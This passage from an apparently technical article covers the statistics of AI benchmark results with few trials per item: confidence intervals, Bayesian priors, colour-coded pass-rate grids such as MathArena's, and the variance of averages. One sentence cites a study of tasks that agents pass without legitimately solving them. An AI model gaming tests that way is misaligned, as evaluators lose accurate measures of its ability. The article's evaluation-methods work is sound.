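Three trials can give only four pass counts, so each method has only four possible intervals. Coverage drops suddenly when p rises past the upper end of one of them. Wilson coverage is lowest, at 83%, when p is just above 0.94 or just below 0.06. The lowest Clopper-Pearson coverage is 97.5%, because no value of p lies above one of that method's intervals and below another, so only one of the two 2.5% allowances for error applies at any given p.

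Bowyer and colleagues consider Clopper-Pearson too wide in practice and recommend Wilson or a Bayesian interval. Brown and colleagues make the same recommendation for 40 trials or fewer. This is sensible advice for an evaluator who puts an interval on every item of a benchmark and wants about 95% of the intervals to contain the true pass probability. But Wilson's coverage is 86% for pass probabilities around 0.95, and a benchmark may consist mostly of such items. If a decision depends on one item, Clopper-Pearson's coverage guarantee for every p is worth the extra width.

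Some recent evaluations report Wilson intervals. *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents* (2026), a study of tasks that agents pass without legitimately solving them, uses them partly because the normal-approximation interval shrinks to a single point when an event never occurs. *WorldArena 2.0* (2026), a benchmark of models for robots, reports them for ten trials per task. One model, Wan 2.2, inserted an HDMI plug in all ten trials, which gives an interval of 72% to 100%, and lifted a bottle in none, which gives 0% to 28%. With only three trials, the interval would have been 44% to 100% for three passes and 0% to 56% for none.

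### Testing a claim with unbroken successes

An evaluator may only want to show, rather than estimate p, that the model passes an item more often than not. The usual test calculates how often the observed result would occur if p were 0.5. The model would then pass three of three trials 12.5% of the time, which is above the conventional 5% limit, so 3 of 3 does not reject p = 0.5. Four of four would occur 6.25% of the time, which is also above the limit. Five of five would occur 3.1% of the time, so if the model passes every trial, five trials are the fewest that reject p = 0.5 at the 5% level.

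To reject any other value of p, the evaluator needs enough passes to bring pⁿ down to 0.05. Solving for n gives

n = ln(0.05) / ln(p)

rounded up to the next whole number:

| Claim | Passes in a row needed |
|---|---|
| p is above 50% | 5 |
| p is above 80% | 14 |
| p is above 90% | 29 |
| p is above 95% | 59 |
| p is above 99% | 299 |

For values near 1, ln(p) is close to −(1 − p), and ln(0.05) is close to −3, so the number of trials is about 3 / (1 − p). This gives 30, 60 and 300 for the last three rows. The rule also applies to failures, so 29 fails in a row support the claim that p is below 10%, while three support only the claim that p is below 63%.

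These tests are one-sided, so they put the whole 5% at one end. The Clopper-Pearson interval puts 2.5% at each end, so its lower limit after five of five is only 48%, and it takes six passes in a row to exclude 50%. The Wilson interval's lower limit is already 51% after four of four, although a model with a 50% chance of passing each trial gets that result one time in sixteen. An evaluator who wants to claim that a model passes more often than not should therefore choose the method before looking at the count.

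A model with p = 0.95 passes more than 90% of the time, but it has only a 23% chance of passing 29 trials in a row, as the rule requires. If the plan allows one failure, the evaluator needs at least 45 passes in 46 trials to support the claim that p exceeds 0.90.

The evaluator also has to fix the number of trials in advance. An evaluator who keeps going until the model passes five times in a row will eventually get those five passes if p is above zero. With p = 0.5, this takes 62 trials on average. Reporting only the last five would make a model that fails half the time look reliable.

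Shared conditions can have a similar effect. For the invented item that a model passes far more often on quiet days than on busy ones, five trials would all pass 30% of the time if they ran on one random day, but only 3% of the time if they ran on separate days. The intervals also assume that the trials are independent.

Singling out an item after seeing the results creates another problem. If a model has p = 0.5 on each of a benchmark's 100 items, it will pass about 12 or 13 of them in all three trials. With five trials, it will pass about three items every time. Each of those three items would pass the test on its own, but alongside the other 97 they look like lucky results. The results on the other items therefore matter when interpreting a count of 3 of 3, but neither the test nor the intervals use them.

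### Adding a prior

An evaluator can use this information in a Bayesian analysis, which starts with a prior, a probability distribution that describes what is known about p before the trials. Following Bayes' rule, the evaluator multiplies the prior probability of each value of p by the chance that this value would produce the observed count, then rescales the products so that they total 1. The result is the posterior, which describes what is known about p after the trials.

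For pass counts, the most convenient prior is the beta distribution, written Beta(a, b). Its density at p is proportional to

pᵃ⁻¹ · (1 − p)ᵇ⁻¹

Beta(1, 1) is uniform, meaning that every value of p is equally likely. If a and b are below 1, most of the probability lies near 0 and 1, and if they are well above 1, it gathers around a / (a + b). After c passes in n trials, the posterior is Beta(a + c, b + n − c), and its mean is

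(a + c) / (a + b + n)

This mean is also the probability that the next trial will pass. The prior has the same effect on it as *a* passes and *b* fails from earlier trials, though *a* and *b* don't have to be whole numbers.

Three passes in three trials can lead to quite different conclusions:

| Prior | Pass probabilities it describes | Mean of p after 3 of 3 | Chance that p is above 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
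| Beta(0.2, 0.2) | About a third below 10%, a third above 90% | 94% | 82% |
| Beta(1, 1) | All values equally common | 80% | 34% |
| Beta(5, 5) | 95% of values between 21% and 79% | 62% | 0.4% |

Three passes on an item make it almost certain that the model nearly always passes that item if the model nearly always passes some items and nearly always fails the rest, but they are mostly luck if it has close to an even chance on nearly every item.

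A posterior also gives a range for p, called a credible interval. With the uniform prior, the 95% credible interval after 3 of 3 is 40% to 99%, which is close to the Wilson interval. If the prior is right, p has a 95% probability of being in this particular range, whereas a 95% confidence interval comes from a method whose ranges contain p 95% of the time.

The uniform prior also gives a 94% probability that p is above 0.5 after 3 of 3, although the test did not reject even odds. These results do not conflict, because the test's 12.5% is the chance of three passes if p is exactly 0.5, whereas the 94% is the chance that p is above 0.5 given three passes. The 94% also depends on the assumption that all values of p were equally likely before the trials.

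*Don't Pass@k* (Hariri, Samandar and colleagues, 2025) proposes using a posterior with a uniform prior for each question in a benchmark. It shows that this ranks models in the same order as their average scores, because the posterior mean is a fixed linear function of the pass count when the number of trials is the same. For the same reason, a common prior never changes the order of single items that all have three trials, but it can when the numbers of trials differ. An item with 1 pass in 1 trial has a higher observed rate than one with 9 in 10, but a lower posterior mean under a uniform prior (67% against 83%).

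### Learning the prior from the other items

An evaluator with a whole benchmark of pass counts doesn't have to guess the prior. Each prior predicts how often each count should occur. For example, the predicted share of items with 3 of 3 is

a(a + 1)(a + 2) / ((a + b)(a + b + 1)(a + b + 2))

The three priors above predict these shares:

| Prior | 0 passes | 1 pass | 2 passes | 3 passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
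| Beta(0.2, 0.2) | 39% | 11% | 11% | 39% |
| Beta(1, 1) | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% |
| Beta(5, 5) | 16% | 34% | 34% | 16% |

If about four-fifths of a benchmark's items have unanimous results, split evenly between passes and fails, Beta(0.2, 0.2) is a reasonable prior for each item's pass probability. If two-thirds of the items have mixed results, Beta(5, 5) fits much better.

This is the beta-binomial model. Pass probabilities vary between items according to a beta distribution, and the count for each item is binomial given its own p. The general formula for the chance of c passes in n trials is

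P(c) = C(n, c) · B(a + c, b + n − c) / B(a, b)

where B is the beta function, the constant that makes a beta density add up to 1. The evaluator chooses the a and b that make all the observed counts together most probable, a method called maximum likelihood. Statisticians call the whole approach empirical Bayes because the prior comes from data.

*How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) uses a beta distribution of pass probabilities to explain how the share of solved problems grows with repeated attempts. In *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models*, Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues (2025) fit this distribution directly to pass counts and use it to predict success over many more attempts than they ran. Their predictions were closer than those of earlier methods to reference results from 10,000 attempts per problem. The method assumes that attempts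 at a problem are independent and have the same probability of passing, so it does not apply when a language model learns from its earlier failures.

Kazdan and colleagues criticise a previous method that sorted observed pass rates into intervals and then fitted a beta distribution to them. Treating observed rates as pass probabilities would be especially misleading with three trials. If the pass probability p follows Beta(5, 5), its standard deviation across items is 15 percentage points, but the standard deviation of the observed rates is 31 points. The extra spread comes from chance variation in each item's three trials. Fitting the beta-binomial model to the pass counts separates this variation from differences in p between items.

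GPT-6 Astra's results on the 36 website items in CUA-SWE are a real example. Fitting the prior to them by maximum likelihood gives roughly Beta(0.18, 0.09). This prior predicts that 25%, 7%, 7% and 61% of items will have 0, 1, 2 and 3 passes, close to the observed 25%, 8%, 6% and 61%. It gives an item with 3 of 3 a 97% chance of passing the next trial, and an item with 0 of 3 a 6% chance. These figures are rough because 36 items are too few to estimate a and b precisely, but the 97% is still far from the 62% that Beta(5, 5) gives for the same 3 of 3.

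The posterior mean is a weighted average of the item's own pass rate, which has weight n / (n + a + b), and the prior mean, which has the remaining weight. Statisticians call this shrinkage because it pulls individual results towards the general average. With three trials, the item's own rate has a weight of 23% under Beta(5, 5) and 92% under the prior fitted to Astra's website results.

*DIAG* (2026), a method for choosing mathematical training questions, uses a simpler form of shrinkage. It sets a = κp̄ and b = κ(1 − p̄), where p̄ is the overall success rate and κ is a small constant, so the prior counts as κ trials. If κ is 2, an item that passes 3 of 3 trials has a posterior mean of 88% when the overall rate is 70%, and 72% when it is 30%. The calculation is short, but the evaluator chooses κ instead of estimating from the counts how much the items differ.

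How much shrinkage improves the estimates depends on the benchmark. If pass probabilities follow Beta(5, 5), the typical error (root mean squared error) of a three-trial pass rate is 28 percentage points, and shrinkage with the right prior reduces it to 13. With a uniform distribution, the error falls from 24 points to 18. With Beta(0.2, 0.2), it barely changes, from 15.4 points to 14.5, because most unanimous results are already close to the true pass probability.

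A prior also improves estimates less when there are more trials. For each of four models, Hasan and colleagues fitted a beta prior to results on 57 Olympiad-level problems, with 24 short attempts per problem. They then predicted how many of six longer attempts would solve each problem. Adding the prior reduced the average error only from 1.06 to 1.04 attempts. With 24 attempts per problem instead of three, each problem's own results largely determined its estimate. The predictions also had to extend from short attempts to longer ones, and a prior on short-attempt success does little to help with that.

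The beta-binomial model can describe repeated judgements as well as repeated attempts. In *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025), language models rated the same items several times, and the ratings of each item agreed far more than independent ratings would. On one version of the benchmark, ten ratings gave only as much information as one or two independent ratings.

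### Unusual items and the choice of prior

A borrowed prior can mislead if the item is unlike the others. Suppose one of the website items depends on an outside service that fails half the time, so that Astra's true pass probability on it is 0.5. Astra passes all three trials one time in eight. When it does, the fitted prior gives a 97% chance that it will pass the next one, because the prior treats the item as one of the many that Astra nearly always passes.

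The error can be worse with a narrower prior. On a benchmark described by Beta(5, 5), the 95% credible interval after 3 of 3 runs from 35% to 85%. An unusual item with a pass probability of 95% falls outside its interval whatever its count from three trials. Even an item that the model always passes needs 40 trials before its posterior mean reaches 90%. Clopper-Pearson avoids this problem because its coverage guarantee holds for every pass probability, while the guarantee from a borrowed prior holds only on average over items that vary as the prior describes.

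Bowyer and colleagues tested a mild case of a wrong prior. They kept the uniform prior but generated the true success rates from narrower distributions, such as Beta(10, 10). The credible intervals were too wide when data were scarce, but this problem shrank quickly as data accumulated. A prior that is too vague is therefore fairly safe, whereas borrowing from other items risks a prior that is too narrow or centred in the wrong place.

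Supporters of shrinkage reply that using no prior doesn't help with the unusual item, since its observed rate after 3 of 3 is 100%, which is even further from 50% than the 97% estimate is. They add that further trials correct the estimate, and do so quickly if the prior is weak. With the prior fitted to Astra's results, one failure after three passes lowers the estimate from 97% to 75%.

Evaluators can also borrow information more selectively if they know how an item differs. *HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues, 2025), a statistical framework from the UK AI Security Institute, uses models that group items into subdomains and subdomains into domains. Each estimate draws on related results at several levels, which statisticians call partial pooling. Items that depend on outside services could form their own group, with their own typical pass rate, but a group with only one or two items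 would still have to borrow most of its information from elsewhere. Luettgau and colleagues recommend the approach for evaluations with fewer than 20 data points. They acknowledge that the analyst must also choose a prior, but see an advantage in making that assumption explicit.

Hariri and colleagues suggest using another model's results on the same question as a prior, such as an older version's results for a newer one. This accounts for the item's peculiarities but assumes that the two versions behave alike. In their method, each earlier trial counts as much as a new one. If the old version failed all three trials and the new version passed all three, the new version's estimated pass rate is 50% with an otherwise uniform prior. That would be a poor estimate if the developer had fixed the weakness that made the old version fail. They demonstrate the possible benefits on simulated data and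 leave a fuller study to later work.

Conclusions about a single item also depend on the assumed shape of the distribution of pass probabilities, which three-trial counts cannot confirm however many other items are tested. The invented benchmarks A and B have differently shaped distributions but produce the same shares of the four counts, as does Beta(1.5, 1.5). Under all three distributions, an item with 3 of 3 has a similar chance of passing its next trial: 73% on A, 79% on B and 75% with the beta distribution. But the chance that the item's pass probability is above 90% is zero on A (where no item exceeds 75%), 57% on B (where some items always pass) and 20% with the beta distribution.

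A borrowed prior is therefore better suited to predicting the next trial than to showing that an item is highly reliable. If an item is important enough to need its own claim, the Clopper-Pearson interval gives a range that does not depend on the other items. For 3 passes in 3 trials, the range is 29% to 100%, and only more trials of the same item can narrow it without assumptions about the others.

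## Sorting pass rates into coloured bands

An evaluator who tests 20 models on 40 items has 800 pass counts to report. Few readers would study 800 intervals, so evaluators often use a grid with one row per model, one column per item, and each cell coloured by pass rate. MathArena, a public mathematics leaderboard run by researchers at ETH Zurich and INSAIT in Sofia, uses such a grid.

### From four answers to one colour

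Balunovic, Dekoninck and colleagues (2025), in *MathArena*, tested more than 50 models on problems from recent mathematics competitions. Where a problem has a single final answer, its cell gets a colour in four steps:

1. The model answers the problem four times, with the settings its developer recommends.
2. Software marks each answer right or wrong. It converts the answer to a symbolic expression, so that 1/2 and 0.5 count as the same. A language model also judges the answer, and a person checks any disagreement.
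3. The number of right answers divided by four is the pass rate, which can only be 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100%.
4. A list of cut-offs assigns the rate to a band, and each band has a colour.

Balunovic and colleagues explain that the colour shows the pass rate out of four attempts, but they give no cut-offs. Lemmata's blog post *AI did well on the 2025 AIME* (February 2025) lists the cut-offs the site used then: green for 4 of 4, yellow for 1 to 3, and red for 0. These may no longer apply. According to *Beyond Benchmarks* (Dekoninck, Jovanović and colleagues, 2026), the site has retired its competition problems in favour of research mathematics, and the number of attempts now varies by benchmark and by model.

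The blog post covers the first of the two 2025 papers of the AIME, an American high-school competition whose answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999. Two OpenAI models, o1 and o3-mini-high, led the table. On Problem 5, o3-mini-high had to list every set of four digits from 1 to 8 that adds up to 18. In one of its four attempts, three of the sets it listed add up to 17, so it passed 3 of 4 and its cell was yellow. On Problem 13, o1 failed once and o3-mini-high failed twice. Both cells were yellow, although Lemmata judged o1 substantially better on that problem after reading the solutions.

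On Problem 14, o1 gave the right answer once, by luck, after completely wrong reasoning. One pass is enough for yellow, although Lemmata counts the problem among those the model could not solve. Because red requires zero passes, a model that cannot solve an item but has a 5% chance of a lucky pass on each trial will get a yellow cell 14% of the time with three trials and 19% with four.

Coloured cells can also mislead readers about the numbers beside them. Lemmata took the site's accuracy column to be the share of problems a model got right in all four runs. Balunovic and colleagues define it as the average over the four runs, and their published scores fit that definition. For example, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 87.5% on the 30 AIME problems of 2025, which is exactly 105 of 120 trials but not a whole number of problems (26.25). A model's accuracy can therefore be well above its share of green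 cells.

The paper uses green to mean more than one thing. In its main results table, green cells mark models released after the competition, which may have seen the problems in training.

### Attainable rates and the edges of bands

With n trials, an item can have only n + 1 pass rates. If the bands don't match those rates, some of them will stay empty or depend on how the evaluator treats ties. Suppose an evaluator divides the scale into five equal bands: 0–20%, 20–40%, 40–60%, 60–80% and 80–100%. A model with a pass probability of 0.5 belongs in the middle band, but its chance of appearing there depends on the number of trials:

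| Trials | Attainable pass rates | Chance that a model with p = 0.5 lands in the 40–60% band |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0, 33, 67, 100% | 0% |
| 4 | 0, 25, 50, 75, 100% | 38% |
| 5 | 0, 20, 40, 60, 80, 100% | 31% |
| 10 | Every multiple of 10% | 45% |
| 100 | Every multiple of 1% | 95% |

Three trials can never produce a score in the middle band. The model lands in one of the two neighbouring bands three times out of four and in an outer band otherwise. A reader who sees no cells in the middle colour might mistake that for evidence that no model had middling results.

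These five bands work well with four trials, since each band contains exactly one attainable rate, but badly with five, because 20%, 40%, 60% and 80% all fall on edges between bands. In the table, each edge belongs to only one of the two bands it separates. If the middle band included both of its edges, the 31% would double.

Band edges also matter with four trials if one edge is at 75%. A model with p = 0.75 passes all four trials 32% of the time and exactly three of them 42% of the time. Its cell is therefore green 32% of the time if green means "above 75%", and 74% of the time if green means "75% or more". A legend that labels one band "50–75%" and the next "75–100%" doesn't show which rule applies.

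The cutoff for the green band can reverse a comparison between two models. Suppose model A passes each of ten items in three of four trials, while model B passes five of the items in all four trials and the other five in only one. A's mean pass rate is 75% and B's is 62.5%. If 3 of 4 counts as green, A has ten green cells and B has five. If it doesn't, A has none and B still has five.

Rounding causes a similar problem. Two passes in three is 66.67%, which most displays show as 67%. If the software compares the exact rate with a cut-off of 67%, the cell falls below the cut-off even though the displayed number meets it. Defining the bands by counts, such as green for 3 or 4 passes out of 4, avoids both problems as long as every cell has the same number of trials.

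Medical researchers face the same choice when they divide patients into groups by blood pressure or weight. Some measures have a recognised cut-off, such as a body mass index of 25 for "overweight". Otherwise researchers use a round number, a value from an earlier study or the median of their own sample. Medians differ between samples, so using them makes studies hard to compare. In *The cost of dichotomising continuous variables*, Altman and Royston (2006) still prefer any of these methods to trying several cut-offs and keeping the most convincing, which exaggerates the difference between the groups and often produces a spurious finding. Similarly, an evaluator who saw the results of A and B before deciding where green begins could choose the winner. Fixing the bands before running the trials prevents this.

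### How often chance changes the colour

The simplest scheme for three trials is red for 0 of 3, amber for 1 or 2, and green for 3 of 3. It has no ambiguous edges. The binomial model gives the chance of each colour, and from these the chance that two models with the same pass probability get different colours on an item:

| Pass probability p | Red | Amber | Green | Two identical models differ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
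| 0.5 | 12.5% | 75.0% | 12.5% | 40.6% |
| 0.7 | 2.7% | 63.0% | 34.3% | 48.5% |
| 0.8 | 0.8% | 48.0% | 51.2% | 50.7% |
| 0.9 | 0.1% | 27.0% | 72.9% | 39.6% |
| 0.95 | under 0.1% | 14.3% | 85.7% | 24.5% |
| 0.99 | under 0.1% | 3.0% | 97.0% | 5.8% |

For a pass probability p below 0.5, the figures are those in the row for 1 − p, with red and green swapped. The last column for p = 0.5 is the sum of the chances that both cells are red (0.125²), amber (0.75²) or green (0.125²), which is 59.4%. The colours differ the other 40.6% of the time. Disagreement is most common near p = 0.8, where green and amber are about equally likely.

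How often these colours are wrong depends on what readers take them to mean. Suppose green means a pass probability above 0.9, red means one below 0.1, and amber means anything between. A model with p = 0.5 then gets the wrong colour 25% of the time, and a model with p = 0.8 gets it 52% of the time. Just below p = 0.9, the error rate is 73%, because the model should be amber but usually passes all three trials and is coloured green. Just above p = 0.9, green is correct, so the error rate drops to 27%. If green instead means that the model always passes, every green cell for a model with p below 1 is an error.

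These errors can look like strengths and weaknesses. Take a model with a pass probability of 0.8 on each of 40 items. On average, its row has about 20 green cells and 19 amber ones, and there is a 27% chance of at least one red cell. If several of the amber cells happen to be geometry problems, a reader may conclude that the model is weak at geometry, although it is equally likely to pass every item.

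A fourth trial reduces some errors and increases others. At p = 0.5, the chance of amber rises from 75% to 87.5%. But a model with p = 0.95 becomes less likely to be green, because green requires every trial to pass:

| Trials | Chance of green at p = 0.95 |
|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 3 | 86% |
| 4 | 81% |
| 10 | 60% |
| 20 | 36% |

More testing therefore makes a good model look worse, which is a problem when models with different numbers of trials share a grid.

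### Unequal trials and partial credit

The number of trials often differs on MathArena's newer benchmarks. One of them, BrokenArXiv, asks models to prove mathematical claims that recent research has shown to be false. The September 2026 edition has 53 claims. In a check of the benchmark's grading, Dekoninck and colleagues list 106 responses from GPT-6.1 Sol, two per claim, but only 53 from Kimi K3.1 Pro.

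If each response either passed or failed, Kimi's cells could only be red or green, while Sol's could also be amber. A model with a pass probability of 0.5 would have no amber cells with one trial, but about half its cells would be amber with two, so its row would look more decisive with less testing.

BrokenArXiv also gives partial credit. A response earns 3 points if it identifies the claim as false, 2 if it admits that its proof is incomplete or that it changed the claim, 1 if it silently changes the claim, and 0 if it presents a proof of the false claim. A single response can therefore score 0%, 33%, 67% or 100%, the same four values as three pass-or-fail trials. A cell at 67% might represent one response that earned 2 points or, on another benchmark, two correct answers out of three.

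GPT-6 Astra never claimed to have proved a false statement in its 168 responses on the August edition. In 77 it identified the statement as false, and in the other 91 it said it could not find a proof. A scheme that reserves green for full marks would colour many of these cells amber. It would do the same for a model that spotted some false claims and confidently "proved" others, even though the two kinds of behaviour call for very different levels of trust.

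### Patterns across many cells

A coloured grid's strengths are easiest to see when many cells agree. One red cell is weak evidence, but if ten models each had an even chance of passing an item, all ten cells in its column would be red only about one time in a billion. A reader notices an all-red column at a glance, but could easily miss the same pattern in a table of 800 percentages.

A solid red column can mean that an item is very hard or that it is flawed. MathArena's maintainers found both kinds of item while building Apex, a set of especially difficult competition problems. They gave each candidate problem to four leading models of August 2025, with four attempts per model. A problem went into Apex if all 16 attempts failed, and into a second set, the Apex Shortlist, if only some did. The two sets correspond to red and amber bands with 16 trials. At a late stage, Apex still contained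 24 problems, but closer checking showed that half had flaws that made them unsolvable. The other 12 became the benchmark, and by 2026 the best score on it was 80%.

Luck still partly decided which set a borderline problem went into. If all four models had a 5% chance of solving a problem on each attempt, the problem would have gone into Apex 44% of the time and into the Shortlist otherwise.

Colours also avoid false precision because they show only the range a pass rate falls in. A reader who sees "66.7%" may assume that the decimal is meaningful, but a fourth trial would change the rate to either 50% or 75%. On MathArena, readers can also click through to the individual answers, so they can use the colours to decide which ones to check. Lemmata used the grid this way to pick out a cell with 3 passes in 4 trials and find the arithmetic slip behind the one failure.

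### What categories lose

Altman and Royston accept that grouping can help present data, especially in tables, but consider it unnecessary for statistical analysis. Their main objection is that it loses information. Splitting a continuous measurement into two groups at the median reduces the power to detect a relationship as much as discarding a third of the data would. In one study of liver disease, a carefully built statistical model explained 31% more of the variation when it used the full range of bilirubin values instead of two groups.

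They also point out that grouping makes individuals just either side of a cut-off look very different and hides large differences within a group. MathArena's scheme of early 2025 had both effects. It gave different colours to counts of 3 of 4 and 4 of 4, which differ by one trial, but the same colour to 1 of 4 and 3 of 4.

For pass counts, Fisher information measures the loss. It describes how precisely data determine an unknown quantity such as p. With n independent trials, a full pass count has information

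n / (p(1 − p))

so doubling the trials doubles the information. If a scheme has several colours and colour j appears with probability Pⱼ, the information in the colour is

Σⱼ (dPⱼ/dp)² / Pⱼ

where dPⱼ/dp is the rate at which that probability changes with p. A colour is informative if its frequency changes quickly as p changes. For three trials with red, amber and green, the formula simplifies to

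3 / (p(1 − p)) − 3

The share of information lost by merging 1 of 3 with 2 of 3 is therefore p(1 − p), which is never more than a quarter. A scheme with only two colours, green for at least two passes and red otherwise, can lose much more:

| Pass probability p | One colour per count | Red, amber, green | Green for at least 2 of 3, otherwise red |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0% lost | 25% lost | 25% lost |
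| 0.8 | 0% lost | 16% lost | 47% lost |
| 0.9 | 0% lost | 9% lost | 68% lost |

A loss of 25% means that a reader who estimates p from the colours of many similar items needs a third more items for the same precision than one who sees the counts. The two-colour scheme does badly at p = 0.9 because 97% of the cells are green, and that share hardly changes when p changes slightly.

If green means that every trial passed and red means that none did, an extra trial can make the colour less informative. At p = 0.5, the full count has information 12 with three trials, and the colour keeps 9 of it. With four trials, the count has 16 and the colour keeps only 8, or half. This happens because the fourth trial puts more cells in the amber band, and the share of amber cells barely changes when p moves slightly from 0.5.

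Altman and Royston note that grouping values into four or five categories can lose quite little information. With three trials, a legend with one colour for each of the four possible counts loses none. Merging 1 of 3 with 2 of 3 saves one colour but has few other benefits. Bands make more sense with 20 or 100 trials, when there are too many counts for readers to tell apart by colour.

Colours can also lead readers to treat a measurement as a verdict. Because traffic lights use red, amber and green, a manager may take a green cell as permission to use the model for that task. But 3 passes in 3 trials are compatible with a pass probability as low as 29%, by the 95% Clopper-Pearson interval. Shades of blue from light to dark would show the same counts without suggesting approval.

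### Choosing the colours

A more basic problem is that some readers can't tell red from green. Crameri, Shephard and Heron (2020) estimate in *The misuse of colour in science communication* that about 8% of men and 0.5% of women worldwide have a colour-vision deficiency. Many of them cannot read a scale that includes red and green of similar lightness. A group of 20 men has an 81% chance of including at least one with such a deficiency. Red and green represent opposite results in this scheme, so confusing them is the worst way to misread it.

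Crameri and colleagues criticise rainbow colour scales partly because yellow, the brightest colour, attracts the eye most but stands for neither the middle nor an end of the scale. In a red, yellow and green grid, yellow does stand for the middle of the scale, but if the shades have the same differences in brightness, readers will notice the mixed counts before the consistent passes and failures. This may suit an evaluator looking for unreliable behaviour, but it is a poor choice for showing which items a model can't solve.

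Crameri and colleagues recommend colour scales in which equal differences in the data look equally large and readers can put the colours in order without the legend, which usually means a steady change from dark to light. The scale should also work for people with colour-vision deficiencies and in black-and-white print. They list several free scales that qualify, including viridis, cividis and batlow. ColorBrewer, a tool originally for maps, supplies sets of separate colours, which suit results with only a few possible counts.

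Crameri and colleagues also warn against scales that add artificial boundaries to smooth data. Pass counts do have real steps, such as the one from 2 of 3 to 3 of 3, but the underlying pass probability can take any value between 0 and 1. Four evenly spaced shades represent the counts accurately, although chance often moves a cell by one shade.

Missing results need their own colour, because otherwise a model that was never tested on a hard benchmark would seem to have failed it. AIMS's *MathArena*, a page from a Stanford research lab, presents MathArena's data as a grid of 104 models and other test subjects by 1,734 items. It replaces the bands with a scale from low to high and marks missing results separately as "Unobserved".

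A palette can also show how uncertain each value is. In *Value-Suppressing Uncertainty Palettes*, Correll, Moritz and Heer propose using many colours where the data are precise and only a few where they are not. At the highest level of uncertainty, different values may share one colour, which keeps readers from seeing differences the data don't support. In an online experiment, people gave uncertainty more weight in their decisions when they used these palettes than when they used conventional maps that encode value and uncertainty separately.

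Using paler, more similar shades for less certain results suits a grid with unequal numbers of trials. Cells with one or two trials could have shades that are hard to tell apart, while cells with 20 trials could use the full range. The method is less useful when every cell has three trials. The Clopper-Pearson intervals for all four possible scores include every pass probability from 30% to 70%, so a strict version would give all the cells nearly the same colour. This would prevent readers from making too much of one cell, but it would also hide a column of ten failures, which is strong evidence even though each cell is weak evidence alone. A designer has to decide whether readers will mostly look up single cells or look for patterns.

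### Cells that average several items

In some grids and charts, each cell or point covers a group of items. The research organisation Epoch AI used MathArena's results to compare models on problems of different difficulty. At the sixth level of its ten-point scale, GPT-5 had the best score, 69%. That level had four AIME problems with four attempts each, so the score corresponds to 11 passes in 16 trials (68.75%). Because four problems is a small sample, Epoch AI also looked at the 15 hardest problems in another competition, HMMT, where GPT-5 scored 78% over 60 trials.

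Both scores would fall in a 60–80% band and have the same colour as a single item with 3 of 4. The colour is much more stable for the larger groups, however. If a model has a pass probability of 0.7 on every item, these are the chances that its cell lands in the correct band:

| What the cell covers | Trials | Chance of the 60–80% band |
|---|---|---|
| One item | 4 | 41% |
| Four items | 16 | 58% |
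| Fifteen items | 60 | 91% |

If the pass probabilities vary between items but still average 0.7, the average pass rate varies slightly less from one set of trials to another than it would if every item had a pass probability of 0.7. Choosing different items could change the average pass rate much more than repeating the trials.

An average also does not show the results of individual items. GPT-5 solved each of the four AIME problems at least once, which led Epoch AI to attribute the gap between 69% and 100% to unreliability. But the 11 passes could have been split 4, 4, 2 and 1, or 3, 3, 3 and 2. In MathArena's early 2025 colours, the first split would give two green cells and two yellow ones, and the second would give four yellow ones. The average alone would also fit counts of 4, 4, 3 and 0, where the model never solved one of the problems.

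Amber is especially ambiguous in a cell that covers several items. For a single item, it means that the model passed some trials and failed others. For a group, it can also mean that the model passed every trial on half of the items and failed every trial on the other half. A user could rely on that model for the tasks it passes, but would have to check all the work of a model that passes each item half the time.

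Some averages include predicted results for trials that were never run. Testing every model on every benchmark would cost too much, so MathArena fills the gaps in its overall score with predictions from a statistical model that gives each language model an ability and each item a difficulty. DeepSeek V4.1, for instance, has an overall score of 40.5% but no published score on ArXivLean, the benchmark of computer-checked proofs. To test the predictions, Dekoninck and colleagues hid the results of one benchmark at a time and predicted each model's score on it. The predictions were off by 5.5 percentage points on average. An error of that size often leaves the colour unchanged, but it can move a score near the edge of a band into the next one.

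## How precise a benchmark average is when each item has few trials

A benchmark average combines many pass counts, so it is more stable than any one of them. The ten-item example, with pass counts of 3, 3, 3, 3, 2, 1, 1, 0, 0 and 0, had a mean pass rate of 53.3%. If an evaluator treats the 30 results as independent coin tosses, the standard error is 9 percentage points. The standard error is the standard deviation an estimate would have if the evaluator repeated the whole experiment many times.

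A score can estimate accuracy on the wider population of items (generalized accuracy) or on these ten items alone (benchmark accuracy). The standard error is 14 points for the first and 6 points for the second, so the 9-point figure is wrong for both.

### Variance between items and within items

Suppose an evaluator draws N items at random from a large population and runs R trials of each. The variance of the mean pass rate follows in three steps:

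1. On an item with pass probability p, a single trial scored 1 or 0 has variance p(1 − p). The average of R independent trials has variance p(1 − p) / R.
2. Items also differ in p. By the law of total variance, the pass rate of a randomly drawn item has a variance equal to the variance of p across items plus the average of p(1 − p) / R.
3. Averaging over N independently drawn items divides this variance by N.

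The result is

variance of the mean pass rate = (between-item variance + within-item variance / R) / N

The between-item variance is the variance of p across items, and the within-item variance is the average of p(1 − p). Raising the number of items, N, shrinks the contribution of both to the variance of the average, while raising the number of trials per item, R, shrinks only the within-item contribution. For benchmark accuracy the items are fixed, so the between-item contribution drops out and the variance of the average is the within-item variance divided by N · R.

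Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, set out this decomposition for language models when most developers published scores without error bars. He treated the questions in a benchmark as a random draw from an unseen "super-population" and warned against calculating one standard error from all the pooled answers.

An evaluator doesn't know the pass probabilities and has to estimate both variances from the counts. For each item with observed pass rate p̂, the within-item part is

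R / (R − 1) · p̂(1 − p̂)

The first factor corrects for p̂(1 − p̂) being too small on average when there are few trials. With three trials, the formula gives 1/3 for a mixed item (one or two passes) and 0 for a unanimous one. The estimated within-item variance is therefore a third of the share of mixed items. In the ten-item example, three items are mixed, so the estimate is 0.10.

The ten observed pass rates have a variance of 0.202. Chance in each item's three trials contributes 0.10 / 3, or 0.033, of this. Subtracting that leaves a between-item variance of 0.169.

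| What the evaluator estimates | Calculation | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Generalized accuracy | √((0.169 + 0.10 / 3) / 10) | 14.2 points |
| Benchmark accuracy | √(0.10 / 30) | 5.8 points |
| Neither (all 30 trials pooled) | √(0.533 · 0.467 / 30) | 9.1 points |

Unlimited trials of the same ten items would reduce the standard error only from 14.2 points to 13.0. Running the 30 trials on 30 different items from the same population, one trial each, would reduce it to about 9.5 points.

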